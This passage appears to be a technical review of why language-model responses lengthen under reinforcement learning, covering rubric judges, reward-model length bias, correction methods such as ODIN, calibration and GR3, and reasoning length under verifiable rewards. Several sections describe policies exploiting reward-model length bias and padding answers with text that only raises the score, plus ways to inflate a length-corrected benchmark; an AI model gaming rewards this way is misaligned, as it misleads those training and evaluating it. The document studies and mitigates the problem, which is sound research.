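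In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that responses grew longer under a wider range of judges. They trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics written by experts. On PRBench, the mean response length grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900 on both, just under the 5,000-token limit. This happened with every judge, including Gemma 4 31B, which agreed with three stronger models on about 90% of criteria.

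By the end of training, 35% to 96% of responses were truncated, depending on the run. A truncated answer to a maths problem usually scores zero, but a truncated response graded with a rubric keeps the credit for every criterion it has already met, so the token limit discourages length much less. These runs also had no effective KL penalty, which might have slowed the drift towards longer responses.

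Some of the added text was probably useful. With most judges, the three stronger models' scores on financial questions rose from 0.23 before training to about 0.45. The run with the highest truncation rate, 96%, reached only 0.38. But these scores come from the same kind of rubric as the reward, so they can't distinguish useful detail from text that only raises the score, and Plesner and colleagues do not claim that they can.

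In one of their HealthBench runs, responses became shorter instead. Qwen3 1.7B, trained with LFM2 24B as its judge, averaged 808 tokens per response at step 9 and about one token by step 49. This judge agreed with the stronger models on only about half of the criteria, roughly what guessing would achieve. Plesner and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but the scoring rule could explain it. HealthBench subtracts points for undesirable content, so an almost empty response scores better than a full one if the judge deducts more points from the full one than it awards.

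On this reading, rubrics lengthen responses when the judge gives credit for added content, and a judge that gives little or no such credit can leave the policy with no incentive to write anything. But the judge can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen3 8B improved from 0.16 to 0.21 on HealthBench's hard questions with the same judge. Perhaps the smaller model was less stable. Once all eight responses to a prompt have shrunk to the same token, a consistent judge gives them equal rewards, so the policy gets no signal to help it recover.

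### The same reward on different prompts

Whether answers get longer also depends on the training prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately while training Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO. One reward checked final answers, and the other came from a reward model trained on preferences. Although the second reward didn't use a rubric, the comparison shows when a reward for open-ended quality leads to longer answers. The loss weighted every token in a batch equally, so the differences can't have come from dividing each response's loss by its length.

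The table shows the median response length on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, and the win rate there after a correction for length.

| Training prompts | Reward | Median tokens | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 668 | 4.3% |
| Maths, or questions from many fields | answer check | 434–440 | 29.9–35.1% |
| Maths | reward model | 400 | 34.3% |
| Questions from many fields | reward model | 528 | 47.8% |
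| Half maths, half chat | reward model | 665 | 54.0% |
| Chat | reward model | 729 | 61.2% |

With the same reward model, models trained on more open-ended prompts gave longer answers. Answers on MATH500, a set of maths problems, did not grow comparably. All the trained models had median answer lengths between 433 and 557 tokens, compared with 466 for the starting model.

Only the model trained entirely on chat wrote longer AlpacaEval answers than the starting model. The starting model is a poor baseline, however, because it often failed to stop. On Arena-Hard, another open-ended benchmark, 25.6% of its responses reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 1.4% after chat training. The mean length fell from 1,444 tokens to 1,062, even though the median rose from 613 to 970.

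Length accounts for only a small part of the chat-trained model's higher win rates. On Arena-Hard, the model trained on chat with a reward model won 79.4% of comparisons, and the model trained on maths with answer checks won 64.2%. Correcting for length and formatting lowered these rates to 77.0% and 62.8%, so the gap barely changed. On AlpacaEval, correcting for length reduced the gap from 38 points to 31. A language model judged all these comparisons, but a second one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also ranked the chat-trained model first.

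The policy has little to add once it has solved a maths problem, but it can nearly always add another suggestion or caveat when asked for advice. This would explain why training with the same reward model led to answers of 400 tokens on maths and 729 on chat.

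## Separating length from quality in a learned reward

To correct a reward model's length bias without discouraging useful detail, developers need to know which part of a score is due to length alone. Most methods from 2023 and 2024 treat the score as a sum, at least implicitly:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

Here $q$ is the score that the content deserves, and $b$ is a bonus that depends only on length. The methods differ in how they estimate the bonus and when they remove it.

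### One price for every token

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

A penalty of $\alpha$ per token fully removes the length bias only when the reward model's bonus for length rises by $\alpha$ per token on every prompt. In the invented example below, the penalty is half a point per 100 tokens, and the bonus rises much faster on one prompt than on the other. The deserved score is what a perfectly fair reward model would give.

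| Prompt | Tokens | Deserved score | Reward model's score | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| | 110 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.45 |
| How do I move abroad with a dog? | 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| | 400 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The extra 100 tokens about Australia add nothing, but the padded answer still wins. The longer answer about the dog should win, but the penalty puts it behind. $\alpha$ has to be at least 0.01 to stop the padded answer from winning, but below 0.004 to keep the useful one ahead.

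Even the best average value is hard to find. The corrected score has no correlation with length when

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{Cov}(r,|y|)}{\text{Var}(|y|)}$$

but Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out that the covariance keeps changing during reinforcement learning, because the policy's answers change. They therefore used a constant and tuned it. Their penalty did raise the scores that a GPT-4 judge gave to answers of a given length, although less than the method they proposed instead.

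Reward models also differ in the scale of their scores, so a length penalty that suits one may be wrong for another. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of 33 published reward models. The mean absolute rank correlation between score and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, and the penalty made some models favour short answers. When eight reward models were used to rank chatbots, the same penalty improved most of the rankings, made one worse and had no effect on another.

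### Giving length its own part of the reward model

Instead of setting a price in advance, developers can try to separate length from quality while the reward model trains. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained two reward models together, a main one with seven billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. The method multiplies their outputs,

$$\hat r(x,y) \propto r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\cdot r_{\text{small}}(x,y)$$

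and trains this product on the preference comparisons. The small model is supposed to absorb the length signal. After training, the researchers dropped it and ran PPO with the main model's score alone.

A simplified version, which adds the two models' score differences inside the logistic function, shows why this can work. Suppose the small model scores the longer answer 2 points higher and the main model scores both answers equally. If people preferred the longer answer, the small model alone predicts that choice with 88% probability, so the main model's update is scaled by only 0.12, compared with 0.5 if it were trained alone. If people preferred the shorter answer, the update is scaled by 0.88, so the main model learns mostly from pairs where length mispredicts the preference.

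The researchers made it hard for the small model to learn anything subtle, rather than adding a length term to the loss. They gave it few parameters and a higher learning rate, and added random noise to its token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens), which blurs the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact. The method assumes that length is the main thing such a model can still learn. If it also learns other easy cues, some of them legitimate, the main model loses those too. This seems to have happened to some extent. In an appendix comparison, the model meant to capture only bias predicted 66.7% of preferences at 7.1 billion parameters, almost as many as the main model's 67.5%.

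PPO with an ordinary reward model raised the average answer length of Alpaca, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from 513 to 689 (probably characters, since the limit was 512 tokens). With the main model's score, the average was 586, so the correction removed more than half of the growth. PPO against the small model alone produced an average of 684, which supports the idea that the small model had learned to favour length. Human evaluators gave the corrected policy a win rate of 57.5% against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win, but they judged only a limited number of answers. The correlation between score and length fell modestly, from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ and from 0.18 to 0.15 for one based on Alpaca.

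Chen, Zhu and colleagues built length into the loss explicitly. Their reward model has two outputs, or heads, which compute a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$ from the same internal features. The sum of the two has to predict people's choices. An extra loss term keeps the heads apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q,|y|)\big| - \rho(r_L,|y|)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over the answers in a training batch. Minimizing this term drives the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. Another term pushes the heads' weight vectors to be perpendicular, so that the two heads draw on different features. A quality head with all-zero weights would satisfy both terms, so the researchers normalized the weights to rule that out. Reinforcement learning then uses $r_Q$ and discards $r_L$.

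The method assumes that a fair score has no linear relation to length. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03. Its accuracy was 69.2%, only slightly below the 70.1% of an ordinary reward model, even though people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

The quality head agreed with people on 82.4% of the test pairs where they had preferred the longer answer, but on only 45.4% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. These figures imply that the quality head favoured the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, down from 78% for the ordinary model but still more often than people did. A near-zero correlation between length and score doesn't rule this out if it is measured across many prompts. If prompts that attract long answers also tend to attract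 low scores, the overall correlation can vanish even though the longer answer to each prompt still scores higher.

The corrected reward still trained better policies. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared policies whose answers had about the same mean length, so that a judge's preference for longer answers could not decide the result. Eight students rated answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths. They preferred the policies trained with *ODIN* at all three lengths, and by a wider margin when the answers were longer.

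### Correcting the scores afterwards

Huang and colleagues wanted a correction that works on any finished reward model. They collect answers that the model has already scored and estimate $\hat b(\ell)$, the average score of answers about $\ell$ characters long. For two answers to the same prompt, the corrected lead of the first is

$$\hat\Delta = (r_1 - r_2) - \big(\hat b(|y_1|) - \hat b(|y_2|)\big)$$

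Suppose a 1,200-character answer scores 1.6 and a 400-character answer scores 1.0, while answers of those lengths average 1.5 and 0.8. Length alone then predicts a lead of 0.7 for the longer answer. Its actual lead is 0.6, so after correcting for length, the shorter answer scores 0.1 higher. The averages are estimated by locally weighted regression, which fits a separate line around each length and gives the nearest answers the most weight.

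This handles some of the problems with a fixed penalty, since the curve adapts to the reward model's scale and need not be straight. But it pools all prompts, so it would still treat the questions about Australia and the dog alike. It also relies on a strong assumption, which Huang and colleagues state openly. For any two lengths, the deserved lead must be zero on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_1 - q_2 \,\big|\, |y_1|, |y_2|\big] = 0$$

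In other words, long answers are on average no better than short ones.

Calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining it with the fixed penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, by an average of 3.11 points. When the researchers used calibrated scores instead of the original ones to choose training pairs for DPO, the length-controlled win rate was about 9.5 points higher for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 points higher for Gemma 2 9B. This metric itself corrects for length, so it favours models trained on a corrected score. DPO also used a fixed set of answers here, whereas in online reinforcement learning the answers keep changing, so developers would have to keep re-estimating the curve.

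That metric comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. On AlpacaEval, a language model compares the answers of the model under evaluation, $m$, with those of a fixed baseline, $b$. The researchers fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

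The $\theta$s measure the general strength of the two models, $\gamma_x$ measures the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$s set how sensitive each model is to that difficulty. In the middle term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\tanh$ makes each further increase in the length difference matter less. Setting this term to zero and averaging over instructions gives the win rate that the regression predicts for answers of equal length. This prediction is hypothetical and assumes that the model's answers would keep their other qualities if they were as long as the baseline's.

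The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Removing the length term narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for that improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

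Dubois and colleagues also found a way to inflate the length-corrected win rate. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted 25.9% at equal length. Adding a small penalty on large values of $\phi$ lowered the prediction to 12.2%, because the fit then attributes losses to the model's weakness first and only the remainder to length.

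### Shortening answers during open-ended training

Two methods from 2026 leave the reward model as it is and build a preference for shorter answers into the training signal. Group relative reward rescaling (GR3), which *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes, multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it:

$$\hat R_i = R_i\,S_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,|y_i|/\bar L}$$

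Here $\bar L$ is the mean length of the responses to the same prompt. With $\alpha = 1/3$, close to the paper's 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, a response half that length keeps 86%, and a response twice that length keeps 60%. Halving the length of an average-length response adds about 0.10 to a reward of 0.9 but only 0.01 to a reward of 0.1.

A subtracted penalty gives a bad response the same bonus for brevity as a good one, so the policy can raise its reward by writing short, useless answers. The difference shows up in the deviation from the group mean, which decides the advantage:

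$$RS - \overline{RS} = R\,(S - \bar S) + \bar S\,(R - \bar R) - \text{Cov}(R,S)$$

The length term $S - \bar S$ is weighted by $R$, so it has little effect when the reward is low, whereas a subtracted length penalty has a constant weight. In the paper's experiments, subtracting the penalty shortened responses quickly and lowered the task reward at every setting tried.

Since $\bar L$ is specific to each prompt, GR3 doesn't penalize an answer about moving abroad for being longer than one about a capital city. But it still penalizes longer answers to the same prompt, whether or not the extra text is useful. The rewards also must not be negative, because shrinking a negative reward brings it closer to zero, which favors longer answers. The researchers ensured this by subtracting the score of a reference answer and applying the logistic function.

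They required that a response with the group's highest reward and average length not get a negative advantage, and chose the largest $\alpha$ that met this condition in at least 99.9% of groups during a short trial phase. Qwen3-8B's answers ended up about as long as before training. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO raised the mean response length on Arena-Hard from 1,139 tokens to 2,374, while GR3 raised it to 1,377. The two methods scored 85.8 and 85.9, up from 66.6.

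Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, argue that changing the reward is risky in open-ended tasks, even with safeguards like these. If each reward changes by $\delta_i$, the advantage becomes proportional to

$$(r_i - \bar r) + (\delta_i - \bar\delta)$$

Graded rewards for answers to the same prompt are often close together, so the second bracketed term can outweigh the first. Training then discourages an answer that the quality reward favoured. A change in the group mean can cause this even if the answer's own reward stayed the same.

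Their alternative computes the advantage $A_i$ from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda\,h_i$$

A response gets a bonus only if its advantage is positive and it is shorter than the average length of positive-advantage responses. The factor $h_i$ grows from 0 at that average to 1 at half of it. The method never lowers an advantage or raises a negative one, so every advantage keeps its sign.

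For each group, the strength $\lambda$ grows with the overall spread of the rewards and shrinks when the favoured responses differ clearly in quality. Brevity therefore counts most when these responses are about equally good.

Here are four invented answers to the question about the dog. Advantages are rewards minus the group mean. They are not divided by the standard deviation, a step Weng and colleagues also left out in their experiments. GR3 uses $\alpha = 0.3$.

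| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage from quality | Penalty of 0.06 per 100 tokens | GR3 | Sign-preserving bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| B | 600 | 0.74 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| C | 200 | 0.60 | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| D | 300 | 0.56 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

B is the best answer, but the ordinary penalty gives it an advantage as low as that of D, the worst answer. The penalty also makes C, a weak but short answer, more likely. GR3 causes the same two reversals to a smaller degree, even though this group meets GR3's condition on $\alpha$. That condition protects the best answer only if that answer is of average length, and B is much longer.

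With the sign-preserving rule, A and B are the favoured answers, and their mean length is 450 tokens. A is a third shorter than that mean, so $h$ is 2/3. At the paper's main settings, $\lambda$ is 0.078 in this example and A's bonus is 0.05. A now ranks slightly above B, but training still encourages both.

Weng and colleagues applied GR3 to stored responses to measure how often such reversals happen. It reversed 5.1% of advantages with a reward model, 11.5% with a language model as judge, and 18.6% with a rubric. When they converted the same rewards to 0 or 1, fewer than 1% of advantages changed sign. GR3's safeguards thus work much better for right-or-wrong rewards than for graded ones.

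They also trained Qwen3-4B with each method and averaged its scores on three benchmarks covering instruction following, difficult chat prompts and creative writing. Lengths include the model's reasoning.

| Training | Average score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 |
| GR3 | 29.2 | 2,824 |
| Sign-preserving bonus | 32.3 | 2,845 |

The bonus beat GR3 by two to four points in each of three repeated training runs, and results with a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, were similar. The researchers ran GR3 themselves, using different prompts and a different algorithm from the original GR3 paper, which found no loss of quality on chat tasks.

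Reversals explain only part of the difference. GR3 kept 75.5% of the improvement from training on quality alone, and 86.8% when the researchers set every reversed advantage to zero. A version of their own method with a fixed $\lambda$ preserved every sign but kept only 82.0%, so adapting the bonus to the group seems to matter about as much as avoiding reversals.

The sign-preserving rule protects useful detail from the length control, but it doesn't remove a reward model's bias, because the quality reward still determines the sign of the advantage. In the example about Australia, the padded answer has the higher reward, so it alone has a positive advantage. No shorter answer qualifies for a bonus, and training reinforces the padding as before. GR3 or a large enough penalty could at least counteract some of that reinforcement.

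### When useful content and length go together

None of these methods observes the deserved score. Averaged over all answers of length $\ell$, the sum from the start of the section becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \ell] = \mathbb{E}[q \mid \ell] + b(\ell)$$

and scored answers reveal only the left-hand side. If scores rise by one point per 100 tokens, that could be 0.9 points of quality and 0.1 of bias, or the reverse. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Calibration assigns the whole point to bias.

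Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a general version of this problem, citing a proof that a model can't learn to separate hidden factors without supervision unless developers build in assumptions. The truncated GPT-4 answers are an extreme case because every bad answer is also short. A regression can attribute the difference to either property, so the small penalty on $\phi$, rather than the data, determines which one it uses.

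Comparisons in which length changes but content does not would show how much a reward model values length itself. Stiennon and colleagues' edits came close, because they improved summaries while shortening them, and a fair reward model should prefer the edited version however it values length. Such pairs are expensive to collect and cover only the kinds of change that editors think of making. Much useful content can't be tested this way, because adding a warning or a missing step to an answer also adds tokens.

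## Growing reasoning length when answers can be checked

A verifiable reward gives no credit for length, so it doesn't need the length corrections that developers apply to reward models. Responses often get longer anyway, most famously in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this model in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Its researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to continue text, and trained it with GRPO on problems with checkable answers. They prompted the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each inside its own tags. The reward had one part for a correct answer and another for following this format.

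During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and mean response length rose from hundreds of tokens to around 10,000. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to use more tokens per problem, and that this encouraged behaviours such as reconsidering earlier steps and exploring other approaches. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), described the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

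The token limit also affected response length. Guo and colleagues raised it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The higher limit gave long responses room to finish and earn the reward. Accuracy ended at 77.9% in this version.

The length curve also shows only the mean length of all responses, so wrong answers may have lengthened much faster than right ones, perhaps because training divided each response's loss by its length.

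### Ten more base models

Zeng and colleagues applied a similar method to ten open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used GRPO, about 8,000 school and competition maths problems, and a reward for correctness alone. They left out the format reward because, in their tests, a strict format reward kept weaker models from exploring and often led to overthinking.

Length rose notably in nine of the ten models. The table shows five of them, with accuracy averaged over six maths benchmarks.

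| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | from about 300 tokens to over 1,200, with three to four times as much verification |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | longer, with much more verification and backtracking |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | slightly longer, with little change in the kinds of reasoning |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 18.6% | longer, but partly gibberish |
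| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 59.5% | no notable growth |

The model whose responses didn't get longer had the largest accuracy gain of the ten, at 22.3 percentage points. Mistral-7B's accuracy more than tripled even though it produced gibberish. Accuracy can therefore rise without longer responses, and when both increase, the added length may not be the cause.

The evidence that longer responses are useful is stronger for the models that learned to verify their work. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses with verification closely tracked the mean length of untruncated responses as both rose. For most of the ten models, fewer than 5% of responses hit the length limit, so truncated text can't explain much of their growth.

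### Training that shortens responses

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B to write short Python programs. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no code block. On 90 held-out problems, the mean score rose from 0.49 to 0.88 for Qwen3 and from 0.61 to 0.88 for GLM4. Median response length fell for both models.

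The starting point probably explains much of the difference from R1-Zero. Early in training, these models already wrote long and sometimes repetitive chains of reasoning, and some responses reached the 4,096-token limit before giving an answer. A shorter response was more likely to contain a program that the software could test. Plesner and colleagues didn't measure how often truncation occurred, so part of the improvement may come from finishing answers and part from writing better programs. They also divided the loss by response length, as R1-Zero did, which shows that this division does not always make responses grow.

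The researchers repeated the training with errors in the reward. For each group of responses, there was a 10% chance that they would reverse every test result. Median length fell along a similar path. This is what one would expect, because reversing a whole group's results also reverses its advantages. If errors occur with probability $p$, the expected advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-2p)\,A$$

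With $p = 0.1$, the average pressure on length has the same direction and 80% of its original strength. This estimate ignores the format penalty, which the researchers never reversed, and GRPO's cap on how far an update can move a token's probability.

Responses can also get shorter because training is going wrong. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 16 updates on each batch of responses, and both length and accuracy fell. When they used one update per batch, length rose throughout training and accuracy held steady.

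### How a reward for correctness changes length

Suppose a model has worked out an answer and can either stop or check it first. It checks with probability $q$. Its answer is right with probability $p_0$ if it stops and $p_1$ if it checks, so the expected reward is $(1-q)\,p_0 + q\,p_1$. If $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of checking, the policy gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = q(1-q)(p_1 - p_0)$$

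Training makes checking more common whenever checking raises the chance of a right answer. Responses get longer because checking takes tokens, even though length does not appear in the formula.

Checking can also do harm. If it corrects a wrong answer with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $d$, then

$$p_1 - p_0 = (1-p_0)\,c - p_0\,d$$

If checking corrects a wrong answer with probability $c$ = 30% and spoils a right one with probability $d$ = 5%, it raises accuracy by 16 percentage points on a hard prompt, where the first answer is right 40% of the time. On an easy prompt, where the first answer is right 95% of the time, it lowers accuracy by about 3 points, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. Checking helps only when the first answer is right less than about 86% of the time.

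The same thing happens in a GRPO group. In this invented example, the model writes four responses to each of two prompts, and the loss weights every token equally.

| Prompt | Tokens | Correct | Advantage | Advantage × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 400 | no | −0.58 | −231 |
| | 600 | no | −0.58 | −346 |
| | 900 | no | −0.58 | −520 |
| | 1,500 | yes | +1.73 | +2,598 |
| Total | | | | +1,501 |
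| Easy | 150 | yes | +0.58 | +87 |
| | 200 | yes | +0.58 | +115 |
| | 250 | yes | +0.58 | +144 |
| | 600 | no | −1.73 | −1,039 |
| Total | | | | −693 |

On the hard prompt, only the longest attempt reached the right answer, so training makes long attempts more likely. On the easy prompt, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one in its longest attempt, so training favours shorter responses. The policy can learn to write more on hard problems and less on easy ones because its probabilities depend on the prompt. However, it uses the same parameters for both prompts, so each update can affect both.

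The change in mean length then depends on the mix of prompts. If all four responses to a problem are wrong, the advantages are zero, so a problem far beyond the model's ability has no effect on length. Zeng and colleagues found that training fails when the problems are too hard for the base model. Once the model improves enough to get all four responses right, the advantages are zero again. The reward then does nothing to remove unnecessary checking, as long as the answers stay right.

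A failed attempt to shorten responses suggests that penalizing long wrong answers helps limit response length. Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained only on the shortest eight, following a published method called GFPO, but responses grew longer than with ordinary training. They suspect that discarding the longest responses also removed the long wrong answers, so training never made those less likely.

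### Wrong answers are longer on average

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found that right answers were shorter on average than wrong ones, the opposite of what one might expect if longer reasoning helps. The table gives mean lengths in tokens. The first two models learned by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The other two don't write such long chains of reasoning.

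| Model | MATH500, correct | MATH500, incorrect | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

The same was true of all four models on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and maths questions, though for Phi-4 the difference was small (383 tokens against 406). Fatemi and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is often unnecessary, and that responses grow during training mainly because of how the loss works. They also suggest that some long responses get stuck, for example in endless repetition, and that the model is then unlikely to recover.

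These averages cover all the questions in a benchmark, though, and the hardest questions tend to produce both long attempts and wrong answers. In the table, correct answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B were more than twice as long on AIME as on the easier MATH500.

In the next example, also invented, longer attempts do better on both kinds of question.

| Question | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Correct |
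|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 50 | 45 |
| | 4,000 | 50 | 48 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 50 | 5 |
| | 14,000 | 50 | 15 |

Over all 200 attempts, correct answers average about 4,800 tokens and incorrect ones about 11,000. This gap comes entirely from question difficulty, though it looks much like the one on MATH500. A model limited to short attempts would get fewer of these questions right.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's attempts at the same problem. They found that each problem had its own best range of reasoning length, and that attempts beyond that range were much less accurate. Preliminary tests on two other reasoning models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, gave similar results. They also noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often returned to ways of setting up a problem that it had already considered.

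Even this comparison does not show that the extra tokens cause the errors. A model can stop early if it finds a solution quickly, but it often keeps going after making a mistake. Long attempts would then be less accurate even if continuing were the best response to a mistake.

### Policies trained to different lengths

Nohara and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They trained many versions of the same model to write responses of different average lengths and compared their accuracy, rather than sorting one model's answers by length.

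The experiments started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. All three models trained on about 17,000 maths problems, and the DeepSeek model also trained separately on code. Every run sampled 16 responses per prompt, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. All versions of a model trained for the same number of steps on a given task.

Two of the five training methods had no explicit control on length. One averaged the loss within each response and the other over all tokens in the group. The other three encouraged shorter responses in different ways:

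- RLOO-LP lowers the reward for a correct response, and lowers it more the longer the response is compared with other correct responses to the same prompt.
- ALP subtracts an amount for every token, and the amount is larger on prompts that the model usually gets right.
- DRPO gives shorter correct responses more weight in the loss.

The researchers varied the strength of these controls to produce policies with a wide range of response lengths. They used all five methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model for maths, but compared only ALP with token averaging in the other experiments. At evaluation, each policy answered every maths competition problem 64 times, and every problem in MATH-500 and the coding benchmarks 16 times.

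| Starting model and test | Result as mean length increased |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, four maths and two coding benchmarks | accuracy rose to a peak, then levelled off or fell |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, 19.5% at over 12,000 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | rose from 13.3% to 21.5%, with no peak |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 | a slight peak among the ALP policies, but the policy without a penalty did as well or slightly better |
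| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | rose from 27.4% to 35.6%, with no peak |

The clearest evidence that long reasoning does harm comes from Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best policy trained with a length penalty scored five points higher than the one trained without it and used about half as many tokens. The evidence is much weaker for Qwen3-1.7B. AIME 2025 was the hardest of the four maths benchmarks, and the researchers think that even the policies with the longest responses may not have reached the best length for it. That would fit Marjanović and colleagues' finding that the best length depends on the problem.

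Policies that wrote short responses also processed fewer tokens during training, so they might have scored poorly only because they learned less. The researchers tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model by comparing policies after equal computing time. The short-response policies had taken more training steps by then, but those with strong length penalties still did worse.

Truncation during evaluation was a possible explanation for the fall in accuracy at long lengths. But raising the evaluation limit from 32,000 tokens to 64,000 left the pattern unchanged, and about as many responses hit the limit as before. This makes it unlikely that many long responses were close to a right answer when they reached the lower limit. The policies with the longest responses may still lose accuracy because more of their responses never end.

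To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues looked at how a policy's repeated answers to the same problem were distributed. The mode is the most frequent answer. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the mode is right, and mode leakage is the average share of responses that give some other answer:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-p_q^{\text{mode}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of problems and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of responses to problem $q$ that give the most frequent answer.

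In the table, three invented policies each answer two problems ten times. The fourth column shows how many times the most common wrong answer to the second problem appears.

| Typical length | Right on problem 1 | Right on problem 2 | Most common wrong answer | Accuracy | Mode accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 1 | 3 | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Medium | 9 | 2 | 7 | 55% | 50% | 20% |
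| Long | 6 | 4 | 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The short policy's answers are scattered because it hasn't converged on a solution to either problem. The medium policy answers consistently, but its usual answer to the second problem is wrong. With long reasoning, the right answer is the most common one on both problems, but individual responses differ from it more often, so overall accuracy drops slightly.

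The real policies followed this pattern in most cases. Mode accuracy kept rising with length after ordinary accuracy had levelled off or started to fall. On MATH-500, leakage for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-1.7B was lowest near the most accurate policies and higher at shorter and longer lengths. For Qwen3-4B-Base, leakage rose steadily with length.

This suggests that long reasoning can still help after a policy's accuracy on single answers has peaked, if developers sample many answers and take the most common one. But they would have to pay for many long responses instead of one.

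The explanation is incomplete. If the most common answer is right on more problems while fewer individual answers are right, the right answer must make up a smaller share of the answers on some problems. Leakage measures how far the answers scatter, but it doesn't explain why long reasoning would scatter them. The model may introduce new errors while checking its work, or get stuck in a loop.

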